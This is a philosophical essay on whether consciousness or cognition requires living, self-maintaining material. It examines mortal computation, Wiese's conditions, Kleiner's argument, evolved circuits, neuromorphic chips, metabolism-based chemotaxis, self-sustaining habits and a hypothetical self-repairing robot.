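A conventional chip represents each 1 or 0 as a voltage. No two transistors are exactly alike, and their voltages shift with temperature, but the circuits treat any voltage above one level as a 1 and any voltage below another as a 0. Each operation passes on a clean 1 or 0, so small errors don't build up. Many machines also store extra digits that let them detect and correct a flipped digit.

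Every type of processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of the operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls the instruction set the boundary between software and hardware. A program specifies which operations to carry out, in what order, and how to use their results. A program that runs on one processor will also run on another with the same instruction set, and normally give the same result, even if the two differ in size, speed and internal design.

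An artificial neural network's knowledge is just as easy to move. It consists of numbers called connection weights, and a second machine that receives a copy of them can do whatever the first learned to do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls such knowledge immortal because it outlasts any particular piece of hardware.

Seth points out that immortal computation takes energy because the machine must correct errors continually, and that the energy needed grows quickly as models become more complex. The usual computer design, the von Neumann architecture, also uses energy to move data because it keeps memory separate from the processor. According to *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023), moving data between the processor and memory on another chip uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data.

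### Hinton's mortal computation

In 2022 Hinton suggested that computers could use less energy and cost less to make if engineers gave up this separation. Each device would then learn to exploit its own peculiarities, including ones that nobody had measured.

A toy example shows why the result would be hard to copy. Suppose an analogue device has to double its input, x. It multiplies x by an adjustable weight, w, but also by a gain, g, which varies from device to device because manufacturing is imprecise. Its output is

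y = g × w × x

To double its input, a device with a gain of 0.8 will learn a weight of 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A device with a gain of 1.25 will learn a weight of 1.6. If someone copies the first device's weight into the second, the second will multiply its input by 3.125 instead of 2. In a network with millions of connections, errors like this would make the copied weights useless, and each new device would have to learn the task for itself. Hinton calls such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner).

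But someone who measured both gains could convert one weight into the other. Kleiner therefore finds two ways to read Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that no outsider fully knows. On the second, it uses properties of the hardware that no Turing machine has. The first kind of mortality is a practical obstacle to copying that better measurement might remove.

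Seth's view that brains avoid spending energy on keeping software separate from hardware also gives him an argument against conscious AI. If brains compute at all, their computations are likely to be mortal, whereas conventional AI relies on immortal ones. Milinkovic and Aru's account of biological computation gives energy a similar role. But brains do spend energy on some error correction. A spike is all or nothing, and the axon rebuilds it along the way, so it arrives about as strong as it began. Low energy use makes it likely that brains separate software from hardware less thoroughly than computers do, but it doesn't show how much of what a brain does could be reproduced in other material.

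### Adding survival to the definition

Hinton's idea concerns what happens to knowledge when a device fails, and it leaves open whether the device does anything to avoid failing. Ororbia and Friston add self-preservation to the idea. They hold that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to surviving in surroundings that could destroy the system.

By their definition, a mortal computer has a boundary and an internal structure that models its surroundings. It has states it needs to stay in, and mechanisms for keeping vital quantities such as temperature within limits. Its inference, learning and structural changes all minimize free energy. Finally, its hardware and software develop together, so that the hardware can physically carry out the computation. Only this last condition is close to Hinton's original idea.

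Ororbia and Friston sort mortal computers into three classes. A homeostatic one keeps its vital quantities within limits, and an allostatic one also adjusts how it regulates them to suit circumstances. Only an autopoietic one repairs and replicates itself, so even under this extended definition a mortal computer need not produce itself.

One of their examples is the homeostat, an electromechanical device that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built. It kept a variable near a target, and when the variable strayed too far, it tried different combinations of switch settings until one worked. It could adapt to physical damage, but it did not rebuild its parts. It is also an odd example of a machine that works for its own survival, because if it never found a good setting, it would presumably have kept searching with its parts intact.

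### Wiese's four conditions

In a more careful account published in 2024, the philosopher Wanja Wiese assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, but allows that an artificial system might carry out the same computations without being conscious. Wiese and Friston (2021) had already tried to distinguish systems that merely simulate conscious beings from systems that are themselves conscious. In a summary from Ruhr University Bochum (2024), Wiese says he finds the free energy principle useful for this because it describes features of conscious organisms that computer simulations and many other artificial systems lack, though artificial systems could have them in principle.

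Wiese needs only one part of the principle, which distinguishes a system's internal states, the external states around it, and the "blanket" states between them. When someone watches a cup fall, the cup is external, much of the activity in their brain is internal, and the blanket includes the cells in the eye that respond to light. If such a system persists, we can describe the changes inside it as changes in its physical states, which Wiese calls its physical dynamics. We can also describe the same changes as revisions of a guess about what is outside, which he calls its computational dynamics.

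A system's physical dynamics determine its computational dynamics, but not the reverse, because the computational description leaves out physical detail. A computer could therefore share a brain's computational dynamics but have very different physical dynamics. In the brain, the computations that accompany consciousness are just another description of what the brain's material is doing. Wiese derives four conditions from this. If his assumptions are right, all conscious organisms meet them. A processor with separate memory generally does not.

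| Wiese's condition | What a system must be like to meet it | A processor with separate memory |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Its hardware strongly constrains the computations that accompany consciousness | Fails, since other machines can run the same program, though it may meet a weak version |
| Energy | It pays a low energy cost for computing, compared with current computers | Fails |
| Causal flow | Causes run through the computation in the same way as through the physical system | Fails, since the processor comes between all the stored values |
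| Existential | It sustains its existence partly by means of these computations | Fails, since it would exist whatever it computed |

Wiese does not think that every conscious machine would have to meet all four conditions. He illustrates the implementation condition with a musical chord. The body of an analogue instrument shapes how the chord sounds, whereas a software synthesizer can imitate many instruments on one machine. But consciousness may have evolved several times, in animals with very different bodies, so any constraint they all share must be very general. An ordinary processor also constrains its computations to some extent, because its design determines which ones it can finish in a reasonable time. The energy condition is not supported by the fact that evolution favours efficient animals, since that is no reason to think an inefficient machine couldn't feel.

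He takes the causal-flow condition most seriously. In the person watching the cup, the cells of the eye act on neurons whose activity encodes the guess about the cup. Suppose a conventional computer simulates the person and the cup. Its memory holds separate numbers for the cup, the eye and the brain. To simulate the eye's effect on the brain, the processor fetches the relevant numbers, calculates a new value and writes it back to memory. The memory locations never act on one another directly, because every influence between them passes through the processor.

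Wiese links this difference to a test, since it might otherwise seem a trivial matter of engineering. In principle, a surgeon could take a biological brain, or one made of silicon neurons, out of a vat and connect it to a body without changing its internal structure. In a conventional simulation of a person and their surroundings, the same processor and memory run both, so no piece of hardware could be removed in this way. An engineer could copy the simulated person's program into a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind.

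Wiese accepts that someone could regard moving the program as good enough, and says he has no conclusive reply. He does argue for some test of this kind. People sometimes say that a simulated storm is wet for the simulated people in it, so whether it counts as a storm depends on the observer's position. Whether something is conscious can't depend on that, so Wiese asks whether a simulated agent could interact with our world as it does with its own. The question is reasonable, but the agent whose program was moved into a robot could also interact with our world, so the test supports a hardware requirement only for someone who already thinks the hardware matters.

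What counts as direct is also unclear. A signal from the eye passes through several relays before it reaches the visual cortex, and chemical transmitters carry it across a gap at each synapse. Wiese requires only that some internal states interact directly with some blanket states, but whether any do depends on how finely one describes the brain. A clearer difference is that stored values in a conventional computer interact only through a single shared component, though nobody has explained why that should prevent experience.

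Even if the causal-flow condition is right, it has nothing to do with upkeep. A chip that combined memory with processing might meet it without ever being repaired, so the condition supports none of the four requirements about self-maintaining material.

The existential condition is closer to a life-based theory. An organism that computed badly for long enough would die. An agent in a virtual world might need virtual food, but the computer running it would keep going even if the agent found none. Wiese suspects that this condition is too strong, partly because it would rule out the possibility that we are conscious inhabitants of a computer simulation, though a life-based theorist is unlikely to mind that consequence.

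But the condition concerns the existence of a whole system, so it supports at most the same-system requirement. Wiese says that neither the relevant parts of the memory nor the computer as a whole exists by virtue of the computations. For an office computer, these two claims are either both true or both false. But if a robot rebuilt its body under the direction of a fixed processor, the robot as a whole would depend on the computations and its memory chip would not, so only the claim about the memory would be true.

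### Kleiner's argument from animals nobody can program

Kleiner argues for a stronger conclusion than Wiese's. He claims that if computational functionalism is true, consciousness must be a mortal computation. Using pain as the example, the main steps are these:

1. If being in pain is a matter of carrying out a certain computation, every creature that can feel pain can carry out that computation.
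2. A program consists of operations from an instruction set, so anything that can carry out the program can carry out those operations.
3. Some creature that can feel pain cannot carry out the operations of any instruction set.
4. So the computation in question is not a program.

The third step assumes that nobody can program a conscious non-human animal as they would a laptop. Kleiner points out that programmers can write a program for any Turing computation. Since the computation behind pain is not a program, it is not a Turing computation. All immortal computations are Turing computations, so the computation behind pain must be mortal.

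The problem is in the second and third steps. A mechanical adding machine adds numbers, as many programs do, but nobody can program it. If anything that carries out a program must be able to carry out a whole instruction set, the same argument would show that no program can add. Kleiner could say instead that a system needs only the operations that the particular program uses. That is much more plausible, but an animal might then be able to carry out those few operations even though nobody could program it, which makes the third step doubtful.

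He might reply that the adding machine and the program carry out different computations that give the same answers. Kleiner distinguishes a mathematical function from the computation that works it out. So do Campero and colleagues, who give the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which take different steps to produce the same sorted list. But if we distinguish computations this finely, a functionalist can say that pain depends on something less specific, which an animal and a program might share.

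The proof also excludes the first reading of Hinton, in which mortal computations are Turing computations that outsiders don't fully know. Kleiner treats every Turing computation as a program and every program as immortal, so no Turing computation can be mortal. His conclusion therefore requires hardware that does something no Turing machine does. The toy device with the unknown gain is not clearly an example, since anyone who measured the gain could calculate the device's output on a laptop as precisely as they liked.

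Seth reaches a similar conclusion about mortal computation, but he notices an apparent contradiction in the proof's result. On some readings of computational functionalism, a good enough simulation of the mortal computation on a conventional computer would be conscious too, so conventional machines could be conscious after all. Seth suggests two ways to resolve this. The simulation may not count, because it carries out different computations from the ones it simulates. Or computational functionalism may be false, in which case, he says, conscious AI is impossible anyway.

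The second way out is too quick, because digital machines could be conscious even if computational functionalism is false. The first is at least consistent. Campero and colleagues observe that a computational functionalist can deny that digital machines are conscious by holding, for example, that the computation has to be analogue. But this position gives up much of functionalism's appeal, which came from the idea that the same computation could take place in many materials. Kleiner allows that immortal computations might be able to realize a mortal one, so he regards his result as only an initial reason to doubt that current AI is conscious.

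The proof does not mention life, so connecting it with life requires the further claim that only living systems can carry out the relevant computations. Seth calls this position "computational biological naturalism", a phrase he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers, and says its defenders would need to explain which computations these are and why only living things can perform them. Pointing out that the computations depend on their hardware would not be enough, because the same is true of computations in some lifeless circuits.

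### Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits

The best-known of these circuits come from the University of Sussex. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary process to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small cells. The user loads a file that sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. Engineers normally design for such chips at a level that ignores the physical details.

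In the evolutionary process, a computer generated a set of configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip and measured how well it performed. The better configurations were more likely to contribute to the next generation, which included random changes. Because the tests took place on the chip itself and not in a simulation, selection could favour configurations that used any physical property of the silicon that improved performance.

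The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that it succeeded after thousands of generations, without external components or a clock. Conventional digital circuits use a clock, a regular ticking signal, so that each part reads its inputs only after they have settled. Without a clock, voltages that are still changing can affect the result.

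The evolved circuit didn't use all the cells in its ten-by-ten area. Some cells had no wired path to the working part of the circuit, yet holding those cells at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They must have influenced the rest by some route that the wiring diagram did not show. This resembles Cao's point about nitric oxide, which passes between neurons that no synapse connects.

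Seth reports that some of Thompson's configurations depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Thompson tried to overcome the temperature dependence by evolving circuits on chips in fridges set to different temperatures.

Thompson's circuits were mortal in something like Hinton's sense. Anyone could copy the configuration file, but the copy might not work in a different place or at a different temperature. Yet the chips did not maintain themselves: they neither made nor repaired their cells, and no other process repaired the cells in response to the signals. If recognizing a tone counts as a very simple kind of cognition, then the circuits' cognition depended closely on their hardware, but they still failed all four requirements.

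An evolved circuit's function can be restored without maintaining its material. Tech Briefs describes simulations by Adrian Stoica for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a logic gate that had evolved to work at 27°C performed worse at 180°C. Running the evolutionary process again produced a version that came close to the desired behaviour. The process, which was not part of the circuit, found a better configuration for the hot circuit but did not repair anything.

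In the reverse case, a robot could make and replace its own standard chips and run ordinary software on them. It would meet the maintained-parts requirement, but its computation would not be mortal, because anyone could copy its program to a laptop. So a system can renew its thinking parts or perform mortal computation without doing the other.

Self-renewal limits how far a mind can depend on its particular parts. An animal's memory can outlast most of the receptor molecules in its synapses. If it depended on the quirks of individual molecules, it would fade as cells replaced them. It must depend either on something that new molecules can preserve, such as the number of receptors in a synapse, or on the few proteins that last. The cells in Thompson's chips were not replaced while his circuits evolved, so swapping one for a slightly different one might well have spoiled a circuit. In this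 respect, a living brain may be less tied to its particular parts than his chips were.

### Could neuromorphic hardware meet the shared-process requirement?

Neuromorphic hardware imitates some features of nervous systems. According to Seth, some of these chips send spikes between their parts and others use analogue computation, which ties what they do more closely to their material. Ororbia and Friston recommend chips that compute inside their memory, such as memristor crossbars.

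A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In a crossbar, one set of wires runs across another, with a memristor at each crossing. An input voltage on a row drives a current through each memristor in that row, and the currents that reach a column add together. If Vᵢ is the voltage on row i, and Gᵢⱼ is how easily the memristor between row i and column j conducts, the total current in column j is

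Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + G₃ⱼV₃ + …

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron calculates, and the conductances are its weights. The component that stores a weight also does the multiplication, so the chip doesn't need to move the weight to a separate processor. Such a chip is much more likely than a conventional one to meet Wiese's causal-flow condition. If it learned weights that suited the quirks of its own memristors, its computation would also be mortal.

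A memristor crossbar would still fail the shared-process requirement, because none of its activity maintains its material. Its signals can change its memristors, somewhat as use strengthens synapses, but repeated switching gradually wears the memristors out. A neuron, by contrast, repairs and replaces the parts its signals act on.

Ordinary computer memory restores stored values by refreshing its charges, and a neuromorphic chip could relearn weights that had drifted. One might count these processes as maintenance, but they preserve information while the material ages just as it would without them. A theorist could loosen the requirement to include them, but it would then have little to do with metabolism.

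A chip coupled to a repair rig, like the invented circuit, could meet the requirement as it stands, but a simpler example already exists. Ororbia and Friston describe an electrochemical device made by putting platinum electrodes into a dish of acidic solution. When current flowed, threads of iron grew between the electrodes. The threads conducted current better than the surrounding solution and dissolved if they carried none. The current therefore maintained the threads that determined its path. When the experimenters rewarded the device, it grew structures that worked as sensors.

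If that counts as a simple form of cognition, the device more plausibly meets the shared-process requirement than a memristor chip does, although it has no cells and no metabolism in the biological sense. Ororbia and Friston present it as a hint of what an autopoietic mortal computer might look like. But the dish set the boundary, as the flask did for the self-sustaining chemicals, and the threads did nothing to keep their power supply running.

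## The view that cognition requires independence from metabolism

In the dish of iron threads, the current that carried signals also kept the threads from dissolving. Some philosophers who tie cognition to life think an arrangement like this would hinder cognition. In their view, a nervous system can support a mind because its fast electrical activity is largely independent of the chemistry that keeps its cells alive.

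In *Cognition and Life* (1997), Moreno, Umerez and Ibáñez say that a useful account of cognition must both ground it in biology and be sufficient to explain it. Maturana's claim that all living is cognition seems to meet the first condition but not the second, because it applies equally to a dog and a dandelion. Moreno and his colleagues proposed that natural cognition began when one autonomous system appeared inside another, the whole organism. A system is autonomous, roughly, if it helps create and maintain the conditions under which it works.

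### The limits of chemical control

In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) explain why organisms might need this second system. Every organism has constructive processes, which build and renew its material, and interactive processes, which exchange matter and energy with its surroundings. In a very simple cell, the same reactions might do both and also absorb small disturbances. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects in almost constant conditions, comes close to this. It produces itself but has hardly any means of adjusting to change.

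To adjust to larger changes, an organism needs a part that can vary while the rest carries on. *E. coli* normally lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, the cell switches on dormant genes and makes enzymes that digest lactose. The DNA directs this chemistry but is not consumed by it. Barandiaran and Moreno call this partial separation "decoupling". They think adaptivity requires it, because whatever distinguishes a good trend from a bad one must be able to change independently of what it regulates.

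Chemical control becomes harder as organisms grow more complex. The more signalling molecules a cell uses, the more likely they are to interfere with the reactions that keep it alive. Molecules also spread slowly over long distances. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a molecule that diffuses one micrometre in a thousandth of a second needs about 17 minutes to diffuse a millimetre. A large body must also coordinate its parts to move as a unit. The single-celled *Paramecium* coordinates the beating of its cilia with an electrical signal that spreads evenly over its surface, but such a signal cannot make different parts of the surface act differently. Neurons can send different signals to different places because they branch and connect selectively.

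This convincingly explains why large, mobile animals have neurons. It supports the claim that cognition requires independence from metabolism less convincingly, since distance and coordination would be problems for any slow, diffuse method of control. Only interference is a reason to keep signals separate from metabolism, and Barandiaran and Moreno do not specify how complex the signals must be before interference becomes a problem.

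### Local independence, global dependence

Barandiaran and Moreno describe the nervous system as "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism. The relation is hierarchical because metabolism builds, maintains and powers the nervous system. The two are decoupled within each neuron because the reactions that maintain the cell interfere as little as possible with the ion channels that carry signals. They are also decoupled in the body as a whole, because processes such as digestion and circulation do not determine which of its many possible patterns of activity the nervous system produces.

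Proponents of this view argue that someone trying to predict what a nervous system will do next would learn little from the metabolic state of its cells or the condition of the animal's other organs. The activity of its neurons and the way the animal is moving and sensing would be much better guides.

Spikes also affect the body through their pattern more than their energy. A muscle uses its own fuel to contract, and the spikes that reach it determine when and how strongly it contracts. Barandiaran and Moreno compare this to two computers connected by a wire, where the receiving machine responds to the sequence of changes in the signal and not to the electrical energy it delivers.

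Even if cognition requires independence from metabolism, an animal still has to eat. When a fox is hungry, signals from its body make it more likely to search for food and to respond to the smell of prey. Circuits shaped by past experience then guide the hunt. A successful hunt feeds every cell in the fox, including the neurons that guided it, but if hunts keep failing, the fox starves and its nervous system dies. Metabolism therefore limits which patterns of behaviour can last over weeks. From second to second, though, a neuron's spikes depend on the scent, the ground and other neurons' spikes, and nothing in its repair chemistry determines whether the fox turns left or right.

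Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, put more weight on the brain's dependence on the body. They point out that the brain needs massive resources and regulation from the rest of the body and is also crucial to regulating the organism's life. They describe brain and body as tightly coupled at multiple levels. Barandiaran and Moreno can accept most of this, because they claim independence only for local processes. The two pairs still disagree about how much of the body a model of thinking could leave out.

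### Closed networks and control mechanisms

Maturana and Varela had already distinguished the activity of the nervous system from the processes that produce it. Maturana treated the nervous system as a problem of organization, which listing what each neuron does would not solve. He and Varela described it as a closed network, in which changes in neural activity always lead to further changes in neural activity. Even a muscle movement affects the network again by altering what the senses register. Maturana compared this to a pilot flying on instruments alone, who only keeps the readings within certain limits while observers on the ground see a skilful landing.

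Closure in this sense differs from self-production. The organism produces the neurons, whereas the closed network consists of relations between the neurons' activities. Closure therefore gives no reason to require that the network's parts be alive. Maturana and Varela connect closure with life through a separate claim, that the organism containing the network produces itself.

Barandiaran and Moreno differ from Maturana and Varela in two ways. Maturana and Varela's closure is all or nothing, but Barandiaran and Moreno describe an autonomy that grows as an animal develops. Maturana and Varela also define autonomy without reference to energy or materials, so the surroundings appear mainly as a source of disturbance. For Barandiaran and Moreno, an organism exists only through a flow of matter and energy, so it needs its surroundings from the start. In *Patterns of Life* (1997), Varela still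 traced significance to the identity that a living thing maintains. Moreno's group agree that significance starts there, but they think cognition adds another kind of significance.

Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, instead distinguish between production and control. Production mechanisms obtain resources, use them to build and repair the body, and move it around. Because surroundings vary and bodies degrade, an organism also needs control mechanisms to regulate production. They ground decision-making in this control, which every organism must exercise to stay alive.

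In the lactose example, the enzymes that digest lactose are part of production, and the molecules that detect lactose and release the dormant genes are part of control. The cell makes both from the same kinds of material, so production and control differ in their roles rather than their composition. Control also need not be fast or electrical. One could accept Bechtel and Bich's account without thinking that cognition needs a nervous system or that a controller must be largely free of metabolic influence. But the controller must do something that the processes it regulates would not do by themselves.

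### Chemotaxis with and without metabolism

Bacteria provide a test of how separate from metabolism adaptive behaviour needs to be. *E. coli* finds food by swimming straight and tumbling at random, and biologists have disagreed about what determines how often it tumbles. In *metabolism-independent* chemotaxis, sensors in the membrane respond to chemicals outside and control the motors through a separate signalling pathway. Metabolism builds this machinery but does not affect its moment-to-moment operation, so the cell approaches sugar because sugar excites its sensors, not because it benefits from the sugar.

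Julius Adler published the classic evidence for this in 1969. He found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolize and ignores some that it metabolizes extensively. Some mutants no longer approached a chemical even though they could still use it as food. For decades afterwards, most researchers assumed that chemotaxis worked independently of metabolism.

Later studies complicated this. The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to a substance that resembles an attractant but that it cannot metabolize. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop approaching that attractant but still approach others. If the cells have some other food they can use, they stop approaching any of the attractants studied. Even *E. coli* sometimes seems to use its metabolism to guide its movement. Adler reported that it is not attracted to glycerol, which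 it metabolizes, but Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later saw it approach glycerol at similar concentrations.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish three possibilities.

| Kind of chemotaxis | What sets how often the cell tumbles | Short-term influence of metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism-independent | Sensors and a separate signalling pathway | None |
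| Metabolism-dependent | Sensors and a pathway that metabolism also affects | Partial |
| Metabolism-based | Metabolism itself, with no special sensors or pathway | Direct |

Nobody had modelled the last of these, so they built a very simple simulated bacterium that works this way. Its metabolism has an energy source (E), a building material (M) and a catalyst (C). The catalyst helps turn energy and material into more catalyst, leaving some low-energy waste. The catalyst also breaks down steadily. If we leave out an intermediate step in the reaction, the rate at which the amount of catalyst changes is roughly

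a × M × E × C − b × C

where a sets how fast the reaction goes and b how fast the catalyst breaks down. The amount of catalyst rises when a × M × E is greater than b, and otherwise it falls or stays the same. A cell that stays too long without either resource loses its catalyst and with it the ability to make more.

One rule connects this chemistry with movement:

probability of tumbling = k × C

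where k is a constant. The bacterium moves around a square area in which the resources are more concentrated in some places than others, and it absorbs them from its immediate surroundings. In a poor area, it has little catalyst and rarely tumbles, so it keeps travelling in a straight line. If this takes it somewhere rich, the catalyst builds up, the cell tumbles more often, and it more or less stays where it is. It has no sensor for food and, unlike *E. coli* in the usual account, does not compare current concentrations with earlier ones.

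A metabolism-independent cell would keep approaching a useless chemical that excited its sensors, but the simulated cell would not, because the chemical would leave its catalyst unchanged. The simulated cell would also tend to leave a place where a poison slowed its metabolism, even if none of its ancestors had met that poison. Because M and E are multiplied together in the equation, it would not settle where there was plenty of one and none of the other. Egbert and colleagues call this an integrative evaluation of the environment. They suggest that the usual assumption of independence may be one reason why it is hard to explain how *E. coli* responds appropriately to about 50 substances with only five types of sensor.

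They present the model as a proof of concept and leave open whether any real bacterium uses this mechanism. They also note that the steering doesn't strictly require the catalyst to make more of itself. A simpler reaction whose product depended on food would have produced much of the same behaviour. So the model shows that metabolism can guide a cell directly, but not that self-production gives the cell an ability that other chemistry could not.

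Relying only on metabolism also has drawbacks. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared four simulated behaviours in a cell that could die from too little food or burst from too much. One adjusted the food supply around the cell towards a fixed target. Another responded to the amount of metabolic product inside the cell, and a third to whether that amount was rising or falling. With each of these three, the cell died in some situations it could have survived. The fourth switched between responding to the surroundings and responding to changes in metabolism, and the cell survived in more situations with it than with any of the others. This fits evidence that *E. coli* and some other bacteria use both kinds of mechanism.

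These results count against part of Barandiaran and Moreno's argument. In 2008 they said that an adaptive system needs a regulatory part that is partly decoupled from its metabolism. Two years later, Barandiaran helped build a model cell that has no such part but still finds food and stays near it. He and Moreno could reply that this cell is too simple to be adaptive in the full sense, or that only more complex behaviour requires decoupling. Either way, the case for independence now depends on what nervous systems can do that such a cell cannot.

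The models are also relevant to the shared-process requirement. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the substance that sets the cell's behaviour also renews the cell's material, so upkeep and control are very closely linked. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, they are largely separate. *E. coli* may therefore meet the requirement in only some of its responses.

### Habits that keep themselves going

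If a nervous system is largely free of metabolism, something else must give its activity order. Barandiaran and Moreno (2006), in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, propose that this activity organizes itself, and write that "the mind has a life of its own". Someone can fail at a cognitive task without harm to their body, and they think the opposite of cognition is something like coma, madness or incoherent behaviour, not death.

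Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a dog called Coggy, who usually greets his owner, Phil, warmly. One day Phil comes home smelling different, and Coggy barks at him. They think this would be hard to explain as an evolved adaptation or a response to a metabolic need. In their view, Coggy barks because the unfamiliar smell disrupts his habitual way of recognizing Phil. But barking at unfamiliar smells could easily be an evolved form of caution. Games, which they also mention, are a better example of behaviour with aims of its own.

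Barandiaran and Moreno describe how such aims might develop. At first, the brain keeps or drops a pattern of activity according to its effects on the body, so an infant animal repeats what gets it fed. As patterns accumulate, they also come to depend on one another, so disrupting one can disturb others. Eventually many persist mainly because they fit the rest. Emotions, which originally helped to regulate the body, now also help to restore coherence among the patterns. In this account, cognition appears when preserving these interdependent patterns becomes the main influence on how the nervous system regulates itself. Barandiaran and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has studied the brain as a whole in the way needed to test this.

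Later work in this tradition gives habits the role that molecules have in a living cell. On this proposal, the self-production that matters for a mind is that of its habits. Each habit leads to behaviour that sustains the habit, as in Di Paolo's example of the smoker. Aguilera (2016), in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, similarly looks for a form of behavioural autonomy that extends the autonomy of living bodies.

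In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran published a computer model of how a habit could maintain itself. As a simulated robot moves, the program records combinations of its sensor readings and motor settings, along with how they were changing at the time. When the robot comes close to a recorded combination again, the record pushes the motors to repeat the earlier change. Each record has a weight, which falls steadily but rises when the robot returns to a similar state.

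Suppose a record loses one unit of weight every second and gains ten each time the robot returns. If the behaviour it encourages brings the robot back every eight seconds, the record gains two units per cycle and the pattern becomes stronger. If the robot takes twelve seconds, the record loses two units per cycle and fades. A pattern therefore lasts only if it keeps bringing about the situations in which it occurs. That depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as the program. A habit of moving back and forth in front of a light could fade if someone took the light away.

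### Could habits persist on fixed hardware?

In one sense they already have, since the 2014 model ran on an ordinary computer. The robot was simulated, but an engineer could connect a similar program to a real one. Its habits would then be real patterns of movement that lasted or faded depending on what the robot did. This would not require the chips to be repaired or the robot to maintain its body.

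An enactive theorist could object that the habits would not be precarious in the right way, because the program lowers the weights by a rule that doesn't depend on any habit. Di Paolo excludes patterns in artificial neural networks on similar grounds. But the processes that let an animal's brain form habits don't depend on any single habit either, so someone who gives up smoking can still learn to play the piano.

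An animal that lost every habit, including those of finding food and eating, would soon die, along with the tissue in which new habits could form. If the robot lost all its habits, its processor would be unharmed and could form new ones. This difference matters if a mind's habits must support the material that makes them possible. But the proposal was that habits sustain themselves as cells do, and for that they need only sustain one another. Requiring them to support their material as well goes back to requiring that bodies produce themselves.

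So habits of this kind could persist on fixed hardware, but they may not amount to a mind. The simulated robot's habits could be as simple as moving back and forth, and nothing in the model suggests that the robot experiences anything. To support the proposal as an account of cognition, its defenders would still have to show that a large enough web of such habits could perceive, remember and decide.

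### The reply from metabolic effects on firing

Someone who thinks signalling and upkeep belong together can reply that real neurons are less independent of metabolism than Barandiaran and Moreno suggest. For example, a neuron's energy supply directly affects its firing through ATP-sensitive potassium channels, which is the kind of local influence that decoupling is supposed to minimize.

The experiments on hungry mice support the reply less than they seem to. The loss of precision in the mice's neurons depended on the hormone leptin, and Barandiaran and Moreno already say that signals from the body modulate the nervous system. The neurons also continued to respond to what the mice saw.

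Learning is a more serious problem for Barandiaran and Moreno, because it relies on the machinery that replaces a neuron's proteins. Spikes may be largely independent of this machinery over a second or two, but an animal's habits last much longer and presumably depend on it. So the theory gives the central role to the kind of brain activity that depends most on upkeep. Barandiaran and Moreno could answer that protein synthesis stores a habit without determining which habit it is, just as paper preserves a poem without affecting its meaning. But the comparison is only partly apt, because neurons make different proteins depending on their activity.

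Even so, the reply shows only that independence is incomplete in animals. Barandiaran and Moreno say that neurons *minimize* interference from metabolism, and their test is only which facts best predict neural activity. A critic would have to show that metabolic influences add something to cognition that other influences could not in order to refute their view.

### Which requirements remain

The view counts most strongly against the shared-process requirement. If Barandiaran and Moreno are right, complex behaviour became possible when signals and upkeep came to affect each other less, so it would be odd to say that a system has a mind only if the two interact. The view also gives no support to the living-parts requirement. Barandiaran and Moreno say that nothing about neurons is particularly revealing except that their interactions create a separate domain of activity, and they intend their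 definition of cognition to cover nervous systems quite unlike ours.

It is harder to tell whether they accept the maintained-parts requirement. They define cognition as occurring in a "hierarchically decoupled" domain within a self-maintaining system, where "hierarchically" means that metabolism produces and maintains the domain's architecture. Taken literally, this definition supports the requirement, because it excludes a processor made in a factory. But their reasons for valuing decoupling concern speed, selective connections and freedom from interference. A manufactured processor could have all of these, so those reasons do not support the requirement.

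In both 2006 and 2008 they say that cognition must occur within a self-maintaining organism, which keeps the same-system requirement in place. In the later paper they add that existing robots lack norms of their own because their bodies have no biological needs. But they also find it awkward for robotics if only things that construct themselves can be cognitive, and they suggest building agents that maintain their own patterns of behaviour instead. If such agents could be cognitive without maintaining their bodies, the same-system requirement would no longer hold. Moreno continues to separate the cognitive domain from the biological one, and in *Cognitive functions are not reducible to biological ones*, Arnellos and Moreno (2022) argue for the separation using minimal visual perception.

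A fixed processor is more independent of metabolism than any brain. If a nervous system can support cognition because of this independence, a body that rebuilt itself under the control of a fixed processor would have at least that advantage. The body could still depend on the processor to find the materials it needed.

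## Fixed processors in self-maintaining bodies

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel describes a robot whose processor finds everything its body needs. He doubts that consciousness requires self-production. But if it does, he thinks engineers could build a self-producing machine with standard AI and ordinary parts.

### A robot that orders its own parts

The robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without electricity. If the upper part of its left leg breaks, the robot detects the fault and orders a replacement. When the replacement arrives, the robot scans it for compatibility, disconnects the damaged piece and fits the new one.

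A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. If the shell cracks, sensors inside detect the light coming through and the robot replaces the damaged section. Some of the parts delivered to the robot are fakes that look right but would ruin it if it installed them, so it has to reject them. Schwitzgebel imagines an arms race between better fakes and better detection.

The robot can replace its processors. It has three, and if one becomes defective, it ejects that one and runs on the other two until a replacement arrives. Engineers already have a method that could identify the defective one. Three processors do the same calculation, and if one gives a different answer from the other two, the system treats it as faulty. Two processors could detect that they disagreed but not which of them was wrong. A new processor would have to copy the others' memory, or it would lack everything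 the robot had learned.

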